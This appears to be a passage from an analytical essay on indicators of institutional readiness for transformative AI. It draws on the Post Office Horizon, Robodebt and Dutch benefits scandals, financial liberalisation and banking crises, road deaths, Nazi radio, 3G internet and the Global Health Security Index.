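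A fall in output during the first year is therefore a poor sign of whether an organisation is absorbing AI well, because a firm that is reorganising successfully may have similar figures to one that is failing. A better sign is whether the firm has kept the routines that worked before. General efficiency may also be a weak sign. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, and that structured management of production predicted which plants used it, while earlier productivity did not.

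### A computer's word against a postmaster's

The doctors in Pittsburgh had expected the new system to save lives, but they counted the deaths and reported about three years after the launch that deaths had risen. The hospital corrected the problems. Some public bodies took much longer to admit that their systems were harming people.

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system now run by Fujitsu, in 1999. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who runs the branch in most cases. Software faults caused many of these shortfalls. Prosecutors won more than 900 convictions in cases that involved Horizon evidence, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of those cases. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, reported in 2025 that about 10,000 people were eligible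 for compensation and that at least 13 may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

The Post Office had early warnings. In 2004 Jason Coyne, an independent expert in a dispute over a branch in Lancashire, judged the system defective. The Post Office settled that case and kept prosecuting other people. In 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters with similar problems. In 2013 Second Sight, an investigation firm hired by the Post Office, reported two faults that had affected 76 branches. In the same month as that report, a lawyer advised the Post Office that its main expert witness had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting after this, but did not tell most of the people already convicted what it had learned.

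Subpostmasters could prove little on their own because the software had no button for disputing a figure and Fujitsu held the records that might have shown a fault. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that rule as Horizon was spreading, and courts then presumed that a computer worked unless someone produced evidence that it didn't. A lawyer could have pointed out in 2000 that the Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and that no outsider was checking the accounts.

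### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the computer correctly carried out a calculation that had no legal basis. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half, the computer would calculate an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those on benefits, and the government would demand money back.

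The government claimed about A$1.76 billion from around 433,000 people in this way. Staff had previously checked around 20,000 such discrepancies a year by hand, often by asking employers for payslips. At its peak, the automated scheme sent about that many notices a week. Recipients had to find the payslips themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years before.

Catherine Holmes's Royal Commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the averaging was inconsistent with the law. From March 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled against debts calculated this way. The government cancelled or recalculated the debts in those cases but did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court.

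In the Netherlands, parents did appeal but lost. The tax authority wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. A parent who could not document a few hundred euros of their own contribution might have to repay the entire year's benefit, often more than €10,000. The authority also chose which claims to examine using a self-learning model, which counted lacking Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

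Officials used the model to select whom to examine, but a harsh reading of the law caused much of the harm. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld that reading until October 2019. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that the authority had acted wrongly towards one large group of parents and should compensate them. Managers disregarded her advice. In August 2017 the national ombudsman also recommended compensation for the same group. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

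### Measuring redress

The Netherlands and Australia both had a right of appeal on paper, so a readiness check for public-sector AI that looked only for such a right would have passed both. How often mistakes are found and whether the agency then corrects them for everyone matter more. An outsider can measure both, but not from appeals alone. Dutch parents rarely won their appeals, which made the tax authority look accurate.

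A better approach is to have independent staff redo a random sample of decisions by hand. Suppose an agency sends out 10,000 demands and the sample suggests 800 are wrong. If 200 people appeal and 120 win, 60% of appeals have succeeded but the agency has corrected only 15% of its mistakes. This measure is fairly hard to fake as long as the agency does not choose the sample or the people who check it. An agency could also run this test on an older system, or on decisions its staff make by hand, before it automates anything.

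Another measure is the time between the first credible finding of a general fault and its correction for everyone. Robodebt continued for about 32 months after the first adverse tribunal ruling. The Dutch court changed its position 26 months after the ombudsman's report. The Post Office kept prosecuting people for about nine years after Coyne's report. Watching for such long delays could have warned people in all three countries while the harm was still growing, but it would not have helped the first victims.

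General measures of governance would not have predicted the harm. In 2015 the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators placed Britain, Australia and the Netherlands in roughly the top tenth of countries for both government effectiveness and the rule of law. Capable administration may even have made the harm worse, because a weaker state would have struggled to find hundreds of thousands of supposed debtors and collect from them. Enforcement capacity is valuable when an agency's decisions are mostly right, but it also lets the agency apply a wrong decision to everyone.

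These three cases can't show that well-governed countries generally do worse with computers. They are famous because journalists, judges and parliamentary inquiries eventually exposed them, and a similar error in a country without those institutions might never have come to light. Counting known scandals would therefore be a bad way to compare countries. A government that audits its automated decisions will find more errors than one that doesn't, so it will look worse at first.

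## Which institutions kept financial liberalisation from ending in crisis?

General governance scores did not predict the Horizon, Robodebt or Dutch benefits scandals, but they seemed much more useful in banking, at least until 2008. From the 1970s onwards, dozens of governments loosened their control of banks, in countries with very different courts and civil services. Economists could therefore test whether the same change did more damage where institutions were weak. A readiness indicator needs evidence of this interaction effect.

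### A policy that spreads like a technology

In a tightly controlled financial system, the government caps the interest that banks charge and pay, influences whom they lend to and keeps new banks out. The economists Ronald McKinnon and Edward Shaw argued in 1973 that such controls discouraged saving and left good projects without money, and many governments came to agree. According to *Financial Liberalization and Financial Fragility* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 1998), Finland first freed interest rates in 1986, Mexico in 1989 and Tanzania in 1993. Many countries also let money cross their borders more freely.

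Liberalisation, like a new machine, reached countries at different times and required other changes alongside it. When the government caps interest rates, a bank can't charge a risky borrower enough to cover the chance of default, so it lends mainly to the government or to people with collateral. Removing the cap lets the bank finance riskier projects, some of them very good. But its staff have never had to assess such projects, nor have government supervisors had to oversee banks that fund them. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache argue that both groups learn these skills gradually, by doing the work.

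Liberalisation also changes incentives. Competition reduces a bank's profits, so its owners have less to lose if it fails and they forfeit their licence. If depositors expect the government to protect them, they have little reason to care what the bank does with their money. Banks allowed to borrow abroad can also borrow dollars and lend them to firms that earn only local currency, and a devaluation can then ruin both the firms and the banks.

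Financial liberalisation is an imperfect analogy for transformative AI. A government chooses when to liberalise and can reverse the decision, as South Korea did when it freed interest rates in 1984, restored controls a few years later and freed rates again in 1991. The same government also runs the bank supervisor, so exposure and capacity are even less independent than they were for electricity. Liberalisation doesn't keep improving as a general-purpose technology does, and its failures spread across borders more easily than failures of electrification such as mill fires.

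### Fifty-three countries, 1980 to 1995

Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache studied 53 countries from 1980 to 1995. They counted a banking crisis if any of four things happened: bad loans exceeded 10% of the banking system's assets, the rescue cost at least 2% of national income, the government nationalised banks on a large scale, or there were extensive bank runs or emergency measures such as a deposit freeze. They treated a country as liberalised from the first year in which it freed some interest rates. This gives a date for every country, but it is a crude measure because it ignores how quickly each one liberalised, which was slowly in Japan and quickly in Mexico.

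They then estimated a logit model, which relates the log-odds of an event to other variables. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The model controlled for economic growth, inflation, real interest rates, the terms of trade, income per person and several features of the banks. Liberalisation raised the log-odds of a crisis by 1.761, which multiplies the odds by about 5.8.

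The danger took time to appear. The researchers found no significant effect when they counted only the first three years after liberalisation, and the effect became clearer when they included the fifth year. A government that checked its banks two years after freeing interest rates might have concluded too early that they were safe. However, part of the delay may come from dating liberalisation from its first step, which in many countries freed only a few rates.

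To test whether institutions mattered, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache let the effect of liberalisation vary with a "law and order" index. A commercial firm that rates countries for investors publishes this index, which runs from 0 to 6. The result was:

effect on the log-odds of a crisis = 1.770 − 0.405 × (law-and-order score)

The last column below applies this to a country that had a 2% chance of a crisis each year before it liberalised. The 2% is an invented starting point.

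| Law-and-order score | Effect on log-odds | Odds multiplied by | Yearly chance of a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.770 | 5.9 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 0.555 | 1.7 | 3.4% |
| 6 | −0.660 | 0.5 | 1.0% |

At the top of the scale, liberalisation appears to make a crisis less likely. Measures of corruption, contract enforcement, bureaucratic quality and income per person gave results in the same direction, all significant at least at the 10% level. Only an index of bureaucratic delay did not reach that level.

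Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache stress in a footnote that these measures describe factors that affect how far a country enforces its laws, not how good those laws are. The finding is therefore about enforcement capacity rather than formal compliance.

### How strong is the law-and-order result?

The study comes closer than most to the test a readiness indicator should pass, but its law-and-order estimate rests on only 22 crises because the index was missing for many countries and years. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the interaction of roughly −0.81 to 0, so the true effect could be twice as large as the estimate or close to zero.

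Wealth is a more serious problem. Income per person interacts with liberalisation in much the same way as law and order does, and because the researchers tested the measures one at a time, their results can't separate the effect of good courts from that of wealth. The published law-and-order regression also has no term for law and order on its own, so if well-governed countries have fewer banking crises whether or not they liberalise, some of that difference would show up in the interaction term.

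The model would also have been a poor warning system. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache counted a warning whenever the estimated chance of a crisis exceeded 5%. Their main model, which left out the institutional measures, gave a warning for 20 of 32 crises, even though it had been fitted to those same crises. The accuracy figures they report imply about 135 false alarms, although some of these came only a few years before a real crisis. The model missed the crises in Sweden and Norway, two of the best-governed countries in the sample, putting the chance of a crisis at 3.3% for Sweden in 1990 and 3.1% for Norway in 1987.

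Liberalisation should also be judged by the benefits it was supposed to bring. Countries that liberalised and then had a crisis ended up with about as much financial development as countries that had neither liberalised nor had a crisis. The exceptions were countries where controls had kept interest rates below inflation. Even with a crisis, they came out ahead by perhaps three quarters of a percentage point of growth a year. These estimates are tentative, but they suggest that keeping the old controls was worse than liberalising for some countries with weak institutions.

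### Compliance with the Basel principles

If enforcement matters more than written rules, a measure of the rules should predict less. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, published its Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision in 1997, and teams from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank grade countries on their compliance. *Basel Core Principles and bank soundness* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2011) compared these grades with the condition of more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries.

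They judged each bank by its Z-score, which is the number of standard deviations its earnings would have to fall below their average to wipe out its capital. If a bank has capital worth 8% of its assets, and its annual earnings average 1% of assets with a standard deviation of 1.5%, its Z-score is (8 + 1) / 1.5 = 6. Neither the overall compliance grade nor the grades on individual principles had a robust relationship with these scores. They also found no robust relationship when they calculated one score for a country's whole banking system.

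This fits the footnote about enforcement, but the contrast is not clear-cut. The graders are supposed to consider what supervisors do as well as what the law says, so the grades don't measure only formal compliance. A Z-score is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a bank that lends recklessly in a boom can have high and steady profits until the boom ends. And a country may tighten its rules because its banks are weak, which would hide any benefit of the rules.

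An earlier study, *Banking on the Principles* (Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Tressel, 2008), found one exception. Banks received better financial strength ratings from Moody's in countries that complied with the principles on information. The main requirement, which Demirgüç-Kunt quotes in a World Bank blog post, is that banks keep records that give the supervisor a true picture of their condition and regularly publish fair accounts. The result held when the researchers controlled for the general quality of institutions, and compliance with the other principles made no robust difference to the ratings.

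Disclosure is a plausible indicator, since nobody can correct a problem that the accounts hide. But rating agencies work from published accounts, so Moody's may have rewarded disclosure partly because it made the agency's job easier. The earlier study got broadly similar results with Z-scores, but the 2011 study found no robust link for any of the principles.

### The search for a threshold

In *Thresholds in the Process of International Financial Integration*, Kose, Prasad and Taylor (2009) tried to determine how good a country's institutions have to be before openness to foreign capital begins to raise economic growth. They studied growth rather than crises, using data on 84 countries from 1975 to 2004, averaged over five-year periods. They measured openness by adding a country's foreign assets to its foreign liabilities and dividing the total by national income.

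Their main threshold variable was private credit as a share of national income, a rough measure of how developed a country's financial system is. They allowed the effect of openness to rise with credit and then level off or fall. One of their two main methods gave this equation, where c is the credit ratio:

effect of openness on growth = −0.0724 + 0.2024c − 0.115c²

The effect is negative when credit is low and reaches zero at c = 0.50, so the estimated threshold is a credit ratio of 50%. The estimate from the other method was 71%. In both equations, the effect turns negative again at very high levels of credit, but Kose and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the curve they chose. By 2000–04, all the industrial countries in the study had passed the 50% threshold, along with 48% of emerging markets and 14% of other developing countries.

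The thresholds also depended on the type of capital. They were 55% and 75% under the two methods for foreign debt, and 34% and 58% for direct investment and shares. This supports the common view that a country needs less preparation to absorb foreign investment in factories and shares than foreign loans.

These figures are too imprecise to put in a law. The confidence intervals are wide, and at many levels of credit they include zero, so the data often can't show whether openness helps or hurts. When Kose and colleagues left out Ireland, Panama and Singapore, which are offshore financial centres, the threshold disappeared and the estimated effect was negative at every level of credit. When they changed the control variables, one method gave a threshold of 63% and the other gave a positive effect at every level. Earlier studies of foreign direct investment had put the threshold anywhere from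 13% to 48%. The median for emerging markets was 32%, so whether a typical one counted as ready depended on which study's threshold was used.

Credit is also an awkward measure because a country can pass the threshold through a reckless lending boom. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache's 1998 study found some evidence that rapid credit growth comes before banking crises. China scored well on this measure although state-owned banks dominated its financial system, and Kose and colleagues mention this as a warning against relying on any single measure.

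Kose and colleagues also found a threshold for institutional quality, using an average of six World Bank governance indicators. Every industrial country was above it, as were 29% of emerging markets and about a fifth of other developing countries. These indicators began in 1996, but the researchers applied each country's later average to the whole period from 1975. Countries that grew quickly may have used the money to build better institutions, so this threshold does not meet the requirement that an indicator be measurable in advance. The researchers found no strong threshold for corruption or the cost of enforcing debts when they tested each separately.

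### The well-governed countries of 2008

The 2008 financial crisis provided new cases on which to test these ideas. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, looked at 107 countries and more than 60 possible causes, nearly all measured in 2006 or earlier. They estimated how badly the crisis hit each country from its economic growth, stock market, exchange rate and credit rating. Iceland fared worst by a wide margin. In 2008 its stock market lost 90% of its value and the price of foreign currency rose by 90%.

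The only robust predictor was how much the stock market had grown relative to the economy between 2003 and 2006. The rule of law, control of corruption and regulatory quality had no significant effect, nor did nearly all measures of how strictly countries regulated their banks. With so many variables tested, chance could have produced the few weaker results. Rose and Spiegel concluded that early-warning systems were unlikely to work well. They already knew when the crisis had happened, whereas a real warning system must also predict the timing.

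A lack of significance doesn't prove that institutions made no difference. The standard error for the rule of law implies that a one-point improvement, which is large on the World Bank's scale, could have gone with a stock market fall anywhere from about 8 percentage points worse to 7 points milder. Rose and Spiegel also collected their data in early 2009, before the recession was over. With later data, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (Rose and Spiegel, 2011) still found few reliable indicators, although countries that had been running current account surpluses seemed better protected and richer countries seemed to suffer more. Their companion paper to the first study found that countries with heavy exposure to American assets or trade did no worse than others, so ties to the United States don't explain the pattern either.

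Giannone, Lenza and Reichlin (2010) found in *Market Freedom and the Global Recession* that, among about 100 countries, those with higher scores for "regulatory quality" had lower growth in 2008 and 2009. Despite its name, a high score on this World Bank index means that a government's policies favour private business, and is little guide to whether it supervises banks strictly. When they separated markets for labour, credit and other business, freedom in credit markets explained the lower growth. By their rough calculation, if Brazil had made its credit market as free as New Zealand's, its average growth over the two years would have been −3.2% instead of 2.2%.

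The result held when Giannone and colleagues added 21 other variables one at a time, and when they averaged results across more than 130 million combinations of variables. Private ownership of banks and openness to foreign banks accounted for it. Interest rate controls, the measure Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache had used to date liberalisation, made no significant difference. For a given level of freedom, countries with larger financial systems lost less output. Giannone and colleagues suspect that private and foreign banks took risks that none of the variables captured, but they could not test this.

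### What the IMF saw in Iceland

Statistical indices can miss things that a visiting expert would notice. Since 1999 the IMF has sent teams to examine countries' financial systems, jointly with the World Bank in developing countries. These Financial Sector Assessment Programs include stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a recession or market crash, and often a check against the Basel principles. They are probably the most thorough readiness assessments by any international body before 2008.

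The IMF's assessments of financial systems did not prevent complacency. In 2006 the IMF assessed Ireland's financial system favourably, but two years later the government had to guarantee the banks. Iceland's banks grew from about the size of the economy in 2003 to nearly ten times its size in 2007. An IMF team visited in 2008 and found that the banks met the minimum requirements and appeared resilient in stress tests, though it also warned of growing vulnerabilities. The three main banks collapsed that October, before the IMF had published the report. The United States, where the crisis began, had never had an assessment, because participation was voluntary. In 2010 the IMF made regular assessments mandatory for 25 important financial centres.

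The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reviewed this record in 2011. It criticised staff for widely believing that large, advanced economies were unlikely to have a financial crisis, and for being reluctant to challenge the governments of those economies. It also found that the IMF had noticed the size of Iceland's banks but had not treated it as an urgent danger. The necessary figures were public, so better data would not have solved the problem.

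### Did 2008 refute the earlier findings?

Studies of the 2008 crisis mostly tested something different from the 1998 study. Rose and Spiegel tested whether countries with a stronger rule of law suffered less (c in the readiness equation), not whether the rule of law changed the effect of liberalisation (d). Giannone and colleagues used a credit-market index that is better understood as a measure of exposure than of capacity, since it mainly reflects how far a government has left lending to private and foreign banks. Their finding that countries with freer credit markets lost more output agrees with the earlier finding that liberalisation is dangerous.

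The 2008 crisis weakens the 1998 equation's implication that a country with excellent law enforcement becomes safer when it liberalises. Iceland, Ireland, Britain and the United States all had strong courts and liberalised banks, and all had severe banking crises. The equation assumes that each extra point of law and order helps by the same amount, which may be true from 0 to 3 but not from 4 to 6. The evidence that liberalisation is especially risky where enforcement is weak still stands, though the earlier doubts about wealth and small numbers remain. Pandemic preparedness scores later placed many of the same rich countries near the top.

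One likely reason for the failure is that good enforcement can't make up for gaps in the rules. International capital rules let banks hold less capital against some loans once they had packaged them into securities, so banks moved loans off their books and could borrow more against the same capital. Much of this was legal, so even an honest inspector backed by excellent courts would have found little to enforce, just as the state electricity commissions had no power over the holding companies. An index of law and order doesn't measure this gap, but a regulator could estimate how much lending falls outside the rules it applies.

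Governance scores also don't measure headroom, the capacity that institutions have to spare. Iceland's institutions might have coped well with banks the size of the economy, but the banks had grown too large for them and owed much of their debt in foreign currencies that the central bank could not print. The obvious indicator of headroom is the size of the banks' debts relative to what the government and central bank could raise to support them, but the calculation also has to include who would pay if the banks failed, which governments seldom settle before they have to. Luxembourg's banks were even larger relative to its economy, yet its crisis was far milder on Rose and Spiegel's measure, probably in part because foreign parent companies owned most of them.

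## Do the same signs explain the harm done by cars, radio and mobile internet?

The evidence that law and order makes financial liberalisation safer rests on only 22 banking crises. Road deaths happen every year in every country that has cars, so researchers have far more data on whether enforcement also limits physical harm. Radio and mobile internet are a different kind of test because the harms people blame on them are mostly political, and the government that should limit those harms may be causing them.

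### Road deaths and income

Between 1975 and 1998, road deaths per person fell by 63% in Canada but rose by 44% in Malaysia and 237% in Colombia. In *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth*, Kopits and Cropper (2003) looked for a pattern in such changes across 88 countries from 1963 to 1999. They compared each country only with itself over time, so a country that always fails to record the same share of its road deaths doesn't distort the result.

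Deaths per person equal vehicles per person multiplied by deaths per vehicle. Kopits and Cropper's estimates for India imply that deaths per 100,000 vehicles fall from 360 to 120 as yearly income per person rises from $1,200 to $4,400 (in 1985 dollars, adjusted for local prices). They also imply that vehicle ownership grows about fivefold over that range, so deaths per person rise. At higher incomes, ownership grows more slowly and deaths per person start to fall. *Traffic Death Around the World*, a summary of the research in the magazine Resources, puts the peak at about $8,600, roughly the income of most European countries in the early 1970s. Other versions of the model put it between $4,800 and $10,800.

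This curve doesn't prove that richer governments manage traffic better. As people get richer, more of them travel inside vehicles, where they are less likely to die in a crash than pedestrians are. They also buy safer vehicles.

However, income doesn't explain everything. With income held constant, one version of Kopits and Cropper's model has India's road death rate more than doubling between 1963 and 1999, while the rate in highly developed countries falls by over 40%. Countries that got cars late could have copied seat belts and drink-driving laws from countries that had cars earlier, so a lack of known remedies was probably not the main problem. Differences in institutions could explain the gap, but so could differences in emergency medicine or the number of motorcycles. Kopits and Cropper also chose the highly developed group by its level of development in 1999, at the end of the period,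 which favours countries where things had gone well.

The old pattern did not continue, either. Kopits and Cropper projected that yearly road deaths worldwide would rise from 957,000 in 2010 to 1.2 million in 2020. The World Health Organization, which calculates its figures differently, estimated 1.24 million deaths in 2010 and about 1.19 million a year more recently. The projection for 2020 was about right, but the expected increase did not happen.

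### What corruption does to road safety

In *Traffic Fatalities and Public Sector Corruption*, Anbarci, Escaleras and Register (2006) used 1,356 yearly observations of countries between 1982 and 2000 and found that corruption played a significant part in road deaths, independently of income.

Corruption could make roads more dangerous. National governments often set the rules on alcohol, seat belts and helmets, while local authorities maintain roads and enforce the law, as *The Political Cycle of Road Traffic Accidents* explains. Bribes can undermine each of these jobs. A driver who can pay off a police officer has less reason to slow down, and a builder who can pay off an inspector may leave out a crash barrier. In an experiment in Delhi, reported in *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2007) offered some applicants a bonus for getting a licence quickly.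 These applicants were more likely to make extra payments through an agent, and more likely to get a licence without knowing how to drive.

Counting safety rules wouldn't show whether they work. *Road safety determinants* (Albalate del Sol and Yarygina, 2015) reviewed earlier research and found that limits on drivers' blood alcohol generally save lives but compulsory vehicle inspections don't seem to. Results for better roads are mixed, perhaps because drivers take more risks on them. One reviewed study concluded that people's general willingness to obey the law matters more than exactly what the law says.

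Road deaths also avoid a problem with many other outcomes, which institutional capacity can affect even without the technology. A place without motor vehicles has no motor vehicle deaths, whatever its institutions, so c in the readiness equation (the effect of capacity without the technology) must be zero. If two places have the same traffic but different death rates, the difference must come from how the traffic affects them, though the reason may be wealth or geography rather than institutions.

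Controlling for income only partly solves this. *Traffic fatalities* (Anbarci, Escaleras and Register, 2009) also linked road deaths to income inequality, using data from 79 countries. Unequal countries tend to be more corrupt, so two separate studies can't show whether inequality or corruption matters more. Controlling for income can also hide part of what institutions do. If a rich country is safer because it can pay its traffic police properly, some of the benefit of good policing will look like a benefit of wealth. *Socio-economic determinants of road traffic accident fatalities* (Grimm and Treibich, 2010) found that deaths no longer rose and then fell with income after accounting for factors that income affects, such as traffic density and alcohol consumption.

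Rates of road death and injury differ even within Europe. *(Why) Do Europeans Drive Differently?* (Rasvanis, Psarras and Panagiotidis, 2026) covers nearly 300 regions from 2000 to 2022. It found that the rule of law, education, income and the size of the informal economy (business that people hide from the authorities) each had a significant effect on deaths and injuries. A large informal economy may be a sign that unlicensed drivers and unsafe vehicles escape notice too.

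Democracy seems to help as well. Albalate del Sol and Yarygina compared 138 countries from 1975 to 2009 and found that more democratic ones had fewer road deaths after controlling for income, road quality and traffic. The effect appeared about four years after a country became democratic and was largest in the sixth year. Elected governments may have more reason to provide things that benefit everyone, but the researchers had no measure of enforcement, so they could not check how the effect came about.

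Overall, the road studies support enforcement capacity as a readiness indicator, but the size of its effect is less clear because nobody has fully separated it from the effect of wealth.

### German radio before and after January 1933

German radio began in 1923, and in the late 1920s it broadcast mainly concerts, lectures and other apolitical programmes. From 1929 the governments of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy at the time, used radio to defend their policies and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took control of broadcasting. Their officials, who had spoken on the radio four times in the previous decade, spoke 28 times in five weeks.

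*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) used these changes to measure how radio affected voting. The researchers calculated signal strength in more than 900 districts from the transmitters' power and location and the terrain, then compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with strong and weak signals. Comparing people who owned radios with people who didn't would have been misleading, because owners were richer and more often lived in cities.

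The broadcasters had put transmitters where they would reach the most listeners, so signal strength was not random either. Adena and colleagues therefore controlled for population, distance from a large city, employment and each district's 1924 vote. As a check, they looked at the 1928 election, when radio was still apolitical, and found no significant relationship between signal strength and the Nazi vote.

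Once radio became political, its effect depended on who controlled it. The Nazis won 18.2% of the vote in September 1930, and Adena and colleagues estimate that they would have won 22.3% without radio. In March 1933 the Nazis won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio. The second estimate is less secure because that election was only partly free. The government had arrested Communist leaders, and Nazi violence was spreading. If intimidation was worse in places with good reception, for reasons the controls don't capture, some of its effect would look like an effect of radio.

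Radio continued to do harm under the dictatorship. People in places with better reception sent more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, and the authorities deported more Jews from those places before 1942, mostly after denunciations by other Germans. But the propaganda had the opposite effect in places with little history of antisemitism, which the researchers measured partly by whether a town had attacked its Jews during the Black Death. So the effect also depended on what listeners already believed, which measures of state capacity don't cover.

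Nazi Germany adopted radio very successfully by the usual measures of diffusion. The share of households with a radio rose from 33% in 1934 to 65% in 1938. The regime organised mass production of a cheap receiver, exempted more people from the licence fee and arranged group listening.

The Nazis also inherited a system that was easy to take over. In the second half of 1932, the previous government put the regional broadcasting companies under the Interior Ministry, and the minister ordered every station to broadcast a daily "Government Hour". An observer at the time could have seen that one ministry controlled all the stations, and that governments had relied on presidential decrees since 1930, when the centrist parties lost their majority in parliament.

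### Mobile internet and trust in government

Third-generation (3G) mobile networks were the first that let people browse the web freely and watch videos on their phones. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined maps of 3G coverage with surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries, from 2008 to 2017. In the average region, 39% of the population gained access over the decade. This lowered the share of people with confidence in their national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. In rural areas, the share fell by 3.5 points.

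Several checks suggest that 3G caused the fall. In regions where coverage increased suddenly, approval of the government dropped afterwards but not before. The older 2G networks, which carried calls and text messages, had no such effect. People's confidence in the local police didn't change, presumably because they could already see how the police behaved. Lightning damages equipment and slows the building of networks, so Guriev and colleagues also used its frequency to isolate differences in coverage that had nothing to do with politics. This method gave a larger effect.

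The change in approval varied widely between countries. Where the government censored the internet, 3G had no effect. The fall was largest where the internet was free but the government controlled newspapers and television. Whether a country was a democracy made no difference. In the eight least corrupt countries, including Denmark, Japan and Switzerland, approval rose. This result is unlikely to be chance, since Guriev and colleagues ranked the countries at random 500 times and almost never got such a strong result. But they averaged corruption over 2000 to 2017, so their measure partly reflects corruption after the networks arrived.

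The fall in trust was not clearly a harm. Counting it as one would make the governments that censored the internet look the best prepared, because their citizens' confidence didn't fall. Some of the lost trust also seems to have been undeserved. Guriev and colleagues measured actual corruption by how much attention it got in expert reports on each country. When it rose by one standard deviation, the share of people who thought their government was clean fell by 2.9 percentage points in regions with full 3G coverage, and by a statistically insignificant 0.4 points in regions with none. The Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of records about offshore companies, also changed opinions more where people had 3G, at least outside the poorest countries.

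Rising trust can be undeserved too. Britain and the Netherlands were among the eight countries where approval rose, although the Post Office and the Dutch tax authority were treating thousands of people unjustly during those years.

Accurate information explains only some of the political effects. In 102 European elections, the average increase in 3G coverage reduced the ruling party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, but other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had only been learning that their governments were bad, one would expect all opposition parties to gain. Populist messages may suit social media better, and false stories may have played a part, but Guriev and colleagues lacked the data to test this systematically. Losing trust can also do harm even when it is deserved, since people who distrust their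 government may ignore its advice in an emergency such as a pandemic.

A better measure of political harm would be the gap between what people believe about their government and what independent investigators find. If a technology narrows that gap, it has done some good even if approval of the government falls. The gap is hardest to measure where the government doesn't let investigators work.

### State capacity and checks on power

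A government with the capacity to enforce its decisions can make roads safer, but it can also fill every home with propaganda. Preventing that propaganda requires checks on power, such as courts, parliaments, elections and independent media that can stop or reverse what a government does. Rich democracies usually have both capacity and checks, so the two are easy to confuse, but Nazi Germany had a great deal of capacity and almost no checks.

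For political harm, the interaction effect d in the readiness equation probably depends on checks:

d = g − h × checks

Here g is the effect of extra capacity on harm when nothing restrains the government, and h is how much each unit of checks reduces that effect. For road deaths, g is probably negative, because even a dictator gains nothing from car crashes. For broadcasting, g is probably positive, because a well-organised dictatorship can spread its message further. If so, extra capacity increases the harm from broadcasting until checks exceed g/h.

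None of these studies estimated g or h. Adena and colleagues compared districts within one country, so they could show that radio's effect changed with who was in control, but not that a weaker state would have done less damage. The two kinds of harm are also hard to separate. The finding about democracy and road deaths suggests that checks help reduce physical harm too, and Robodebt showed that a capable agency can do harm in a democracy when courts are slow to stop it.

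Checks are also harder to measure than enforcement. The Weimar Republic had courts, elections and a parliament, so it would have scored well on a checklist of formal institutions. More useful questions would have been whether a minister could replace the head of a broadcaster without anyone else's consent, and whether opposition parties had a right to airtime that the government could not withdraw. The answers can change quickly. Road safety took years to improve after countries became democratic, but German radio began supporting the Nazis within days of Hitler's appointment. An assessment of checks therefore has to cover how easily the next government could remove them.

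## Did countries scored as prepared for a pandemic do better?

Researchers who study banks, cars and broadcasting have mostly looked for signs of readiness after learning which countries did well. COVID-19 allows a better test because in October 2019, months before it spread around the world, a new index scored 195 countries on how well they could handle an epidemic. Unlike a technology, a virus isn't something people adopt for its benefits, so this case can only show how well institutions limit harm. But few readiness scores of any kind have been tested so soon and so severely, and some assessments of AI risk now draw on this index.

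### The ranking of October 2019

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington, produced the Global Health Security Index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The index is based on 140 questions about each country, which researchers answered from public sources, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. The questions fall into six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting and reporting them, responding quickly, treating the sick, complying with international norms, and "risk environment", which covers the political, social and economic conditions that make a country vulnerable.

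The average score on the 2019 Global Health Security Index was 40.2 out of 100, and NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) stated that no country was fully prepared. The United States ranked first with 83.5, and the United Kingdom ranked second. By July 2021, the United States had reported 186 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people and the United Kingdom 194, compared with 71 in Canada and fewer than one in New Zealand, according to *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19* (Brown, Dattilo and Rockey, 2025). Several early studies found that countries with higher scores had generally reported more cases and deaths.

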